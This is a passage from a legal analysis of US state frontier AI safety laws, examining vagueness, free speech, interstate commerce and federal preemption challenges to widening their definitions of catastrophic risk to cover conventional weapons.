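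California had offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. The judges called these extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. A company could not tell from the act whether those counted as detriment. The company might also be liable if a single child among millions reacted badly.

The state argued that "best interests" has a settled meaning in family law. The judges agreed, but said the meaning is settled only because a family court looks closely at one child's circumstances. A website has to make one decision in advance for every child who might use it.

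The requirement that a company know, or have reason to know, of the harm did not cure the vagueness either. Such a requirement can do so if it concerns plain facts, such as whether a buyer plans to make drugs, but a company can't know that something is "materially detrimental" if nobody can say what that means.

The design code ruling gives supporters of SB 1047's clause reason to worry. The state lost even though the code regulated businesses and carried only civil penalties, of up to $7,500 per child, and even though the state offered clear examples. SB 1047's phrase "other grave harms to public safety and security" is also undefined, and an AI developer, like a website, has to judge the harm in advance for a very large number of users.

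The AI clause differs from the design code in important ways. The design code set no minimum level of harm, so it might have covered a bad night's sleep. Harm comparable to 50 deaths is a much smaller and more recognisable category. The AI clause also concerns harm to the public, not one person's reaction. The AI laws use the word "material" too, but the main problem with the design code was the unlimited range of things that could be detrimental.

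Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a law firm's summary, concludes that open-ended standards remain vulnerable if the statute gives no concrete direction. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, from a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, stresses that the judges objected only to certain terms. These readings can both be right. The decision is preliminary and does not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but federal trial judges in California would have to take it seriously.

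### Narrowing the clause, and what it would then miss

A state defending SB 1047's clause could ask the court to narrow it instead of striking it down. The usual tool is *ejusdem generis*, the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to those on the list.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains the rule with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to "pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may disturb it but has not violated the sign's ban, because every example on the sign involves harassing the animals directly. In the case itself, prosecutors had charged a man who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021, under a law whose first part banned destroying evidence and whose second part banned "otherwise" obstructing an official proceeding. Six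 of the nine justices held that the second part covered only interference with evidence and other things used in the proceeding.

The court had done something similar in the case of a fisherman accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard after an officer had measured them. The law banned destroying any "record, document, or tangible object". According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS limits the “tangible objects” covered by 18 U.S.C. 1519’s evidence destruction* (2015), four justices rejected the broad reading after looking at the law's origins, its title and the neighbouring words. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yates v. United States* (2015) that a tangible object "is an object that's tangible".

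State courts make the final decision on what state laws mean, but they use the same rule of interpretation. To apply it to SB 1047's clause, they would need to decide what the listed dangers have in common. If a court decided that the list is about unusual weapons and AI systems acting without people in charge, the clause would be fairly clear, but it would not cover a man who asks a model for help with an ordinary bomb. If the court decided instead that the dangers share only their scale, the clause would cover that case, but the list would hardly narrow the clause, and the objection about vagueness would apply again.

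The main difficulty with restoring the clause is that the interpretation that makes it easiest to defend may also make it useless for conventional weapons.

Opponents of covering the bombing would have good arguments. In *Fischer*, the justices were reluctant to let a general phrase make the specific items before it pointless. If "other grave harms" covered help with any weapon, the legislature would have had little reason to name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. SB 53's opening findings also don't mention bombs. The justices in *Fischer* used a law's history similarly, reasoning that Congress had probably not meant the law to go far beyond the scandal that prompted it.

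Supporters could answer that the clause requires only similar severity, so a court should not add another requirement, such as an unusual type of weapon. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally. Their reading is reasonable, and perhaps the better one, but the Supreme Court's rulings on the residual clause in *Johnson* show how unpredictable such arguments can be. In 2008 the Court held that a crime had to resemble the listed ones in kind as well as in risk. Three years later it said that the level of risk would normally decide whether a crime qualified.

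That history also shows that narrowing a clause may not save it. The 2008 ruling limited the residual clause to "purposeful, violent, and aggressive" conduct, and the court struck down the clause anyway seven years later. The court said in a footnote in *Fischer* that this does not discredit the method of narrowing. Even so, a state could not be sure that a narrower reading would be clear enough.

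A legislature could avoid the problem by stating the clause's scope explicitly, for example by covering other grave harms "regardless of the type of weapon". But legislators who write that have more or less named conventional weapons, and they may not need the rest of the clause.

A regulator could also help clarify the clause. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that administrative rules will often be enough to clarify an uncertain standard in economic regulation. It also said that a federal court must consider any narrower reading offered by a state court or enforcement agency. New York's AI office could use its rulemaking power to publish examples before the state enforces the clause.

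### How the answer changes from duty to duty

The current laws use their definition in several duties that are lighter than SB 1047's release ban, and a vague definition would cause more problems for some of these duties than for others.

If California restored SB 1047's clause on other harms of comparable severity, three companies could respond differently. One might add bombs and drones to its framework, another attacks on the power grid, and a third election interference. All three choices might be reasonable, but after a bombing, the attorney general could accuse the second and third companies of leaving out an obvious danger. Almost any omission looks careless once the harm has happened, so arbitrary enforcement is the greater worry here.

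The duty to follow the framework is much safer, because a company that breaks a promise in its own framework can't easily claim that it didn't understand the words. To protect the rest of the duty, the legislature could say that a company complies if it lists the other harms it considered and explains its choices. This would be similar to the European duty to search for other risks.

Incident-reporting requirements are the easiest to defend when the harm has already happened. The company knows roughly how many people died and what its model did, so it would be making the kind of real-world judgement that the Supreme Court approved in *Johnson*. Under the existing thresholds, the company would mostly be counting. Under SB 1047's clause, it might have only 72 hours in New York or Illinois to decide whether 40 deaths are comparable to 50. If in doubt, it could report anyway, which is far less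 burdensome than delaying a model's release.

Reports of a model deceiving its developer are less straightforward. They can be required even if no one has been hurt, so the company would again have to forecast harm, and an open-ended definition would make that harder.

A vague clause would be most dangerous in the ban on false statements, because that ban penalises speech directly. Today a company that says its model poses no catastrophic risk knows which dangers the statement covers. Under SB 1047's clause, the statement might be false because of a danger the company had never considered. Its lawyers would probably tell it to say less, although a disclosure law is meant to make companies say more.

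California's experience with the design code suggests that the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith can't save a standard that is too vague to understand. But the exception may help a company more than "reason to know" does, because the company could argue that it reasonably read "comparable severity" to exclude the danger in question. The company could also protect itself by making specific claims, such as that its tests found no uplift for chemical weapons, instead of denying all catastrophic risk.

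Engineers and auditors, as well as companies, would need to understand the definition. An engineer who reports a danger is protected only if the danger could result from a catastrophic risk, so the engineer would have to guess whether a grave harm of some other kind qualifies. In Illinois, auditors would have to decide whether a company's framework had left out something it should have covered.

If a court struck down a catch-all clause, the rest of the law would probably survive. *Johnson* left the four listed crimes in force. In the design code case, the Ninth Circuit said that California courts ask whether the invalid part can be separated from the rest, and whether the legislature would have wanted the rest without it. The second question should be easy to answer for SB 53, because the legislature has already passed the law without the clause. The state would mostly lose time and legal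 fees, although parts of the design code were still on hold almost four years after the legislature passed it.

### Why naming weapons raises a different problem

A law can be clear and still cover too much. The shop in *Hoffman Estates* complained that the ordinance might apply to items with innocent uses, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought the shop was confusing breadth with vagueness. If a state court had read the ordinance to cover every kind of pipe, a seller of corncob pipes could have called it unwise or excessive, but not vague.

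An amendment that names conventional weapons is mostly in the same position. Explosives, rifles and missiles are familiar objects, and defining a conventional weapon as any weapon that is not CBRN puts every weapon in one group or the other. The meaning of "weapon" is less certain. A truck is not built as a weapon, but someone can use it as one by driving it into a crowd. A company might reasonably ask whether the amendment covers that, and the legislature could answer by adding a sentence to the text.

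The amendment would be clearer still if it borrowed the federal term "destructive device," which would cover a grenade in a safety report just as it does in a gun prosecution. California failed when it tried to borrow "best interests" from family law, but the meaning of that phrase depends on the circumstances of a particular child.

Autonomous weapons are harder to define, particularly if a person chooses a crowd and the software chooses the victims. The justices wrote in *Johnson* that "even clear laws produce close cases", so this difficulty would probably not make the whole amendment void.

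The objection that a law is too broad is weaker in court than in a legislative hearing. The justices in *Hoffman Estates* found it rational to regulate items that have both lawful and unlawful uses, and gave the right to sell smoking accessories only minimal protection. On that reasoning, a state could require a developer to assess how much its model helps people make bombs, even though most people who ask about explosives are miners, students or novelists. A chatbot's answers may have more constitutional protection than a pipe, but that argument depends on the right to free speech, not on vagueness.

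If the amendment has no exclusion for lawful arms makers, a developer that sells a model to a munitions contractor may know exactly what it has to assess and still think the requirement is absurd. A court would probably leave that complaint to the legislature.

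## Free speech and interstate commerce challenges to a wider disclosure duty

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, so a company can object to a law that makes it publish an assessment of how dangerous its product is. The three state AI laws are already open to that objection, and adding bombs or drones to their lists of covered harms would probably not make it much stronger. Restoring SB 1047's clause on other harms of comparable severity would make it much stronger, because companies would have to say publicly which other harms they consider grave. Companies could also object that one state should not regulate an industry that sells nationwide, but that argument is weak and hardly depends on which harms the laws cover.

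The closest case is *xAI v. Bonta*, which concerns a different California AI law and is now on appeal.

### The three levels of review

Lawyers call a legal duty to say something "compelled speech". The right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions, and companies as well as people. Elon Musk's AI company xAI stresses both points in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices. But governments have long required companies to print ingredients, side effects and health warnings, and courts review many of these laws leniently. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the result often depends on which of three tests a judge picks.

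| Level of review | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. |
| Intermediate (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | For commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

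*Zauderer* was about lawyers who advertised that clients would pay no fee unless they won. Ohio required the advertisements to say whether a losing client would still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court saw little reason to protect a lawyer's wish to leave that out. Companies that oppose disclosure laws argue that *Zauderer*'s lenient test applies only to misleading advertisements like these. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority view. In 2019, for example, the Ninth Circuit used *Zauderer* to uphold a local rule requiring phone shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines.

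The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" has been harder to meet since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres. Those notices concerned abortion, an obvious political controversy. Courts have since found scientific disputes controversial too, and have blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods.

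### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets and was too vague, and it asked for a preliminary injunction against enforcement.

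On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, of a federal trial court in California, refused to block the state's AI training disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his reasoning at length. He first considered whether the required summaries of training data were commercial speech. In the Ninth Circuit, that category includes information about an "actual or potential" sale as well as advertisements. Bernal thought the summaries fit because they help people choose between models. For instance, someone who wants medical answers might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

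xAI said California was really trying to influence its models' political views, and pointed to a passage about biased data in the legislative record. Bernal replied that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the law itself suggested a plan to steer what models say.

Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate review because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found it hard to believe that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries, but further evidence might show that the summaries had little value or that California had demanded more than it needed. xAI had therefore shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not the likelihood it needed for an injunction.

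The vagueness claim also failed at this stage. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" was not very clear alone, but noted that a precise list of topics followed it. xAI objected that it could not know what else to include because the list was not exhaustive. Bernal answered that a law can be clear enough with no list at all, so an incomplete one was probably sufficient. xAI also claimed that the word "dataset" was unclear, but it had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

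Supporters of a catch-all could cite this to argue that a list can be open-ended, but it would help them only a little, because a developer already knows what data it used, whereas SB 1047's clause would require it to search for harms that have not happened. Eight days later, the Ninth Circuit treated undefined harms more strictly in its ruling on the children's design code.

In the appeal, No. 26-1591, California's attorney general told the Ninth Circuit in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that asks for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that on November 18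 xAI again asked the judges to reverse Bernal, and that they had published no decision by November 28.

A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. The article quotes a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, calling xAI's chances "probably pretty low". But a win for California might not settle much about the frontier laws. A requirement to disclose facts about training data is easier to defend than a requirement to disclose estimates of danger, so judges could uphold AB 2013 without deciding whether a state can require a risk assessment.

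### Two defeats for California in 2024

The Ninth Circuit has blocked two California laws that required companies to report on sensitive subjects, and opponents of SB 53 would cite both.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals judges applied strict scrutiny. They accepted that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech. But California had chosen the categories, and a platform that reported whether and how it moderated each one would reveal its opinions on what the judges called "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

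The other case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, involved the same children's design code that the Ninth Circuit considered again in 2026. The 2024 ruling concerned a duty to assess in writing the risks an online service posed to children and to plan how to reduce them. The judges applied strict review here too, because companies had to "opine on" the risk that children would see harmful content. The state could demand these assessments but had to keep them confidential, and that confidentiality alone was not enough for the duty to survive review.

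This second ruling is more worrying for California because SB 53 also requires written risk assessments. But the design code made companies judge which lawful material might harm a child, and a judge could see that as state pressure to remove the material. Whether a model can help someone build a working bomb is a narrower question, and tests can help answer it.

The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug makers to file reports with a state agency explaining the factors behind certain price increases. The agency publishes the reports unless they contain protected trade secrets. Two of the three judges treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the duty under intermediate review. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* explains that the majority thought the rules for direct public disclosure did not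 fully fit reports to a government. Judge Carlos Bea would have struck the duty down under strict review. The decision helps the AI laws because it upheld a duty to disclose a company's reasons for raising a price, which are hardly plain facts like an ingredient list.

That help may not last, because the drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked for the federal government's views. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, writes that the court hears roughly 70 to 75 percent of cases in which it makes this request. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which wants the Oregon law struck down, but the request suggests that the court is interested. No later step in the case is known.

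California's climate disclosure laws offer another comparison. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit stopped California from enforcing SB 261 during an appeal but let SB 253 go ahead, according to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). This is consistent with courts accepting required measurements more readily than required forecasts, although a temporary order is weak evidence of how the judges would finally rule.

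### Is a weapons-risk report fact or opinion?

A developer's report would contain both fact and opinion. Suppose an uplift trial finds that novices using the developer's model score 30 percent higher at planning an attack. That result is a fact about the product, but if the developer adds that the remaining risk is acceptable, it is giving an opinion. The current laws require summaries of both the assessment and its results, so a report would normally include some judgement.

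The framework is easier to defend because it describes the company's own policy, with thresholds the company chose. It therefore resembles the existing terms of service that the judges in *X Corp.* thought might be commercial speech. Developers also write their frameworks in their own words. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California in the xAI appeal, makes the same point about training-data summaries.

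But the state chose the subject, so a developer that thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated must still publish a document about "catastrophic risk". Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue, and a challenger could say that SB 53 does this.

Another problem with calling the reports commercial is that Bernal's reasoning depended on people who were choosing an AI model. A business might well want to know about a model's dangerous abilities before building a product on it, but the people most at risk from a bombing are spectators at the stadium, who are not buying anything. The link to a sale is even weaker when the developer keeps a model for its own staff. Developers send the summaries about internal use confidentially to the state, which makes *Stolfi* helpful, but the 2024 children's case shows that confidential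 reporting to the state may not be enough.

Preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for disclosure than helping shoppers. xAI concedes in a footnote to its Supreme Court brief that health and safety warnings may qualify for *Zauderer* review. A risk assessment is longer and less certain than a warning label, but its purpose is similar.

A court would most likely apply intermediate review to the frameworks and test results and uphold them. Its ruling on the more general statements about risk is harder to predict. If it applied strict review, it would surely accept that saving lives is a compelling interest, but California would have to explain why companies must publish their assessments rather than send them to the state privately.

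### How each amendment would affect the free speech argument

Covering conventional weapons would add a subject to a developer's disclosures without changing the kind of statement it has to make. If a state can require a company to report whether its model helps people make nerve gas, it is hard to see why a report on whether the model helps them make truck bombs would be more a matter of opinion.

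Guns are the possible exception, because they are politically controversial. But controversy does not always defeat a disclosure rule. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Anne Arundel County* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld a county's requirement that gun shops hand out leaflets on suicide prevention. A developer would have a better objection if it had to explain which questions about guns its model should answer, since that would closely resemble the moderation reports in *X Corp*. A legislature could avoid the problem by asking only about help with mass-casualty attacks, or by using the federal term "destructive device", which excludes ordinary firearms.

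The same approach would work for autonomous weapons. People disagree strongly about whether anyone should build them, so a company could fairly object to a duty to state its position. But it can test whether its model can write working targeting software.

SB 1047's clause would make the required disclosures more like the reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. A company would have to decide which harms outside the list were "grave", assess them and publish a summary. If it thought the clause might cover election interference, it would be publishing its views on a contentious political subject. The catch-all with thresholds leaves less room for opinion because its thresholds are based on deaths and damage, but the company would still choose which causes to discuss. A longer required report would also make it easier to argue that the state asked for more than it needed.

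Evidence of uplift therefore matters in court as well as in the legislature. Under intermediate review, the state must show that disclosure directly advances its interest. For conventional weapons, the state could cite the Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots, but a challenger would reply that the test did not measure uplift. A study that found substantial uplift would make the amendment much easier to defend.

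Federal judges in New York and Illinois might see this differently. The appeals court that covers New York has applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising since 2001, when it upheld a labeling requirement for products containing mercury. In 2006, the appeals court that covers Illinois struck down a requirement that shops put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion, so SB 1047's clause might do particularly badly in that court.

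### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case on interstate commerce is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may almost never pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, and the justices unanimously rejected that rule. The producers did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers.

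The producers also relied on an older test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. They lost by five votes to four, but the five justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges cannot sensibly weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concerns, while others thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden. Most of the court kept the test, so a company could still use it to challenge a state AI law.

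An interstate commerce challenge would be difficult to win. The AI laws apply the same thresholds to developers wherever they are based, and many leading developers are in California. Pork producers had to rebuild barns or give up a large market, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and publish the same documents online. More recently, a federal court dismissed a drug industry group's challenge to a Colorado law, partly because the group had not shown that the law controlled business outside the state (Law360's *Colo. Exits Pharma Group's Challenge Of Drug Discount Law*).

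A wider definition would add to the existing burden, but the added burden would fall on the same companies and have the same effects outside the state. If California named conventional weapons and the other two states did not, developers could write one report covering the longest list, since the shorter lists don't forbid them to discuss more. Three differently worded catch-alls would be a greater nuisance, because a company might have to make three judgements about what counts. Even so, a state can defend inconvenient duties much more easily than duties that contradict one another.

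SB 53 is slightly more exposed to an interstate commerce challenge than RAISE because it has no express geographic limit. A developer with no customers, staff or computers in California would have a better argument against enforcement, but it would have that argument under the current list of harms too.

### Whether anyone has sued

No lawsuit challenging SB 53 on free speech or interstate commerce grounds is known, although the law has been in force for almost a year. None is known against RAISE or SB 315 either, though a very recent filing might have gone unnoticed. The November 2026 lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) is against AI companies, not these laws.

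The industry is willing to go to court. xAI sued over Colorado's AI law in April (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*), and in October California faced a new First Amendment suit over warnings on social media (Bilyk (2026), *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). Companies may not have challenged SB 53 because it places little burden on them. xAI published a frontier AI framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Its main complaint about AB 2013 was the loss of trade secrets, which SB 53 lets developers redact.

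The lack of suits against New York and Illinois is less informative because their laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027. A company that waited as long as xAI did to challenge AB 2013 would sue in the last days of December 2026.

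## Federal preemption: orders, lawsuits and bills in Congress

Federal law does not stop California, New York or Illinois from adding conventional weapons to their frontier AI laws. President Trump has ordered federal officials to fight state AI laws, but he can't repeal them, and Congress has not passed a bill that would. Several proposals in Congress would override at least some of them. The leading House bill would block most changes to the three states' frontier laws, but a quirk in its drafting might let states require reports on the weapons its definition omits.

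### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt expressly, by barring state laws on a subject. A court can also find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one, or where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. Preemption always requires a federal law, which can be the Constitution itself, a statute, a treaty, or a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make.

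An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work for him. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of some Mexican prisoners because an international court had found that the United States violated their treaty rights. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, holding that the president could not make that treaty obligation binding on the states unless Congress acted.

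Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, targets state AI laws indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. It directed the Commerce Department to identify the state laws it considered onerous, and tied some federal broadband money to whether a state had any. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards, and directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

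None of these steps cancels a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge, and it would have few good arguments against the frontier laws. No federal statute on catastrophic AI risk exists for them to conflict with, and the interstate commerce argument is weak. The commission can preempt only within the powers Congress gave it, and its statutes on telephones, broadcasting and cable give it no obvious authority over frontier models. The prospect of losing broadband money could still influence a legislature, and a governor deciding whether to sign a wider definition would have to consider that loss, but the amendment would be valid.

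### The Colorado lawsuit

xAI sued over Colorado's SB 24-205 on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) announced later that month that it had moved to intervene on xAI's side. The law was not a frontier safety law but required developers and users of AI systems to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending.

It objected on equal protection grounds that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The announcement did not rely on preemption or interstate commerce.

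There is no known ruling on that claim. Colorado's legislature has since replaced the law with a milder one, SB 189 (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The state's politicians had been arguing about how to soften the original law, and had already postponed it, well before xAI sued, so it would be wrong to credit the lawsuit with the change.

The case gives little guidance on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. A duty to assess whether a model can help someone build a bomb does not treat anyone differently by race or sex, so the government would need another argument to challenge these laws. As far as the public record shows, no one has sued over any of the three.

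One possible reason is that the administration has become more worried about the same risks. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, describes a marked shift after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. The White House then ordered a voluntary programme to test frontier models before release. That order would make it awkward for the government to argue in court that publishing test results is an unreasonable burden. This is a guess about motives, and an amendment could change the administration's thinking. Adding SB 1047's clause on other harms of comparable severity would give the task force vagueness and free speech arguments that the current closed list does not.

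### What the proposals in Congress would do to a later amendment

| Proposal | Stage | Effect on a later state amendment naming conventional weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | Would block pre-release duties for three years; duties after release might survive |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Introduced in the House | Would probably block incident reports; might allow risk disclosures |
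| Senate draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation when reported | Would probably block it |
| Updated FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Summary released, bill text to follow | Reportedly would allow stronger state laws |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal, November 2026 | Outline | Reportedly would allow stronger state laws |

The first of these proposals is a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would not let any state "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a company does before release, including evaluating whether the model meets safety thresholds. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could preempt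 all three frontier laws. If it did, amending the definition in those laws would have no effect, at least on testing and planning before release.

The draft exempts state laws on activities "upon or after" release, so California might still be able to make a developer report a bombing planned with help from its released model. Bullock doubts that states could do much under this exception. He expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. If companies can obey a rule only by changing how they build a model, he expects it to be preempted even if it is worded as a rule about deployment. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court did not let California get around a federal law on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of the meat instead. That reasoning seriously threatens assessment duties, but it is less of a threat to a duty to report something that has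 already happened.

The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Bullock cares more about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable, than about the existing laws the ban would displace. An amendment widening the definition of catastrophic risk would be that kind of new law. Since states could not even "establish" a forbidden law during the ban, a legislature that passed such an amendment in those three years might have to pass it again afterwards.

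Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits, or incident reporting. Unlike the June ban, it has no expiry date.

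The bill does not define "new". It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes. In that case the three current laws would stay as they are, and a state that wanted to add conventional weapons would have to do so before the act passed. Or it could mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, whenever the state created them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, which suggests that the sponsors wanted to displace existing duties too. On either reading, a later amendment that fell within the three areas would be at risk of preemption.

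An amendment on conventional weapons would less clearly fall within the areas that section 9 preempts. The areas for disclosures and audits both depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines with a closed list that includes cyber weapons but not conventional ones. On a literal reading, section 9 would therefore not preempt a state law that made developers disclose how much their models help with truck bombs. Congress would be taking over the dangers that state laws already cover and leaving conventional weapons, which those laws don't cover, to the states.

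Probably no one intended this, and developers would have good replies. The bill also covers disclosures about a model's capabilities that relate to assessing catastrophic risks. A company would probably test for help with bombs and nerve gas in the same assessment and publish the results in the same document, so a judge might be unwilling to separate them. Courts can also find that a state law conflicts with federal law even when the express preemption clause doesn't cover it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag that fell outside the express preemption clause in the federal car safety law, because the suit would have obstructed a federal plan to phase in different kinds of restraint. A developer could argue that Congress chose a short list on purpose and that a longer state list obstructs that choice.

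Incident reporting is a clearer case, because there the bill refers to "safety or security incidents" in general and to an undefined "catastrophic harm". A bombing that kills 200 people easily fits those words. A state could therefore end up with the power to make a developer assess the risk of a bombing but not the power to make it report one that occurs.

A state could improve its chances of avoiding preemption by putting conventional weapons in a separate statute under a different name, such as "mass-casualty weapons risk", so that no duty in it depended on the term Congress had taken over. The state's laws would be more complicated, and developers would have to follow two sets of definitions, but this might be the only version that survives. It would work less well for SB 1047's clause, which defines other harms by comparison with the listed ones and so can't easily be separated from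 them.

The bill would still let states set rules for the AI systems their own governments buy, so California could ask any company selling the state a frontier model for an assessment of conventional weapons risk. A wider definition in California's whistleblower law also has a good chance of surviving, because Section 9 concerns what developers disclose, not what their employees report.

If the FRONTIER Act did freeze the states' lists, only Congress could add to them. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but could not add a new kind of harm.

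The definition would also matter more in federal law than in state law, because the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that violated such an order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. Adding conventional weapons to the definition would let the secretary stop a model that was helping people plan bombings, a power that SB 53 does not contain. Adding SB 1047's clause would bring back the problem that bill had in 2024, but with prison sentences attached, and courts would examine the clause's wording much more strictly.

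In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. A California amendment would probably not survive, but the loss might matter less than under the House bill, because a duty of care normally requires a company to guard against any harm it should reasonably foresee. That might cover help with a bombing even if the law named no weapons.

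Two days after that report, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and ARI (2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a federal floor that states could build on. In separate principles, ARI would allow some preemption if the federal law were strong enough, but only of the specific function Congress had taken over, and never by implication. The last condition would prevent a developer from using the argument from *Geier*.

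On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the bill text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced a rival plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Both proposals would reportedly let states keep stronger laws.

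If so, much will depend on how Congress defines "stronger". The federal health privacy rules, for example, do not preempt state laws that are "more stringent", and lawyers have to compare the two provision by provision. A state law that matched the federal list and added conventional weapons should pass such a test easily. SB 53 lacks the federal item on cyber weapons, so if California added only conventional weapons, its law would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. California could avoid that argument by adding both.

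### The change of control in Congress

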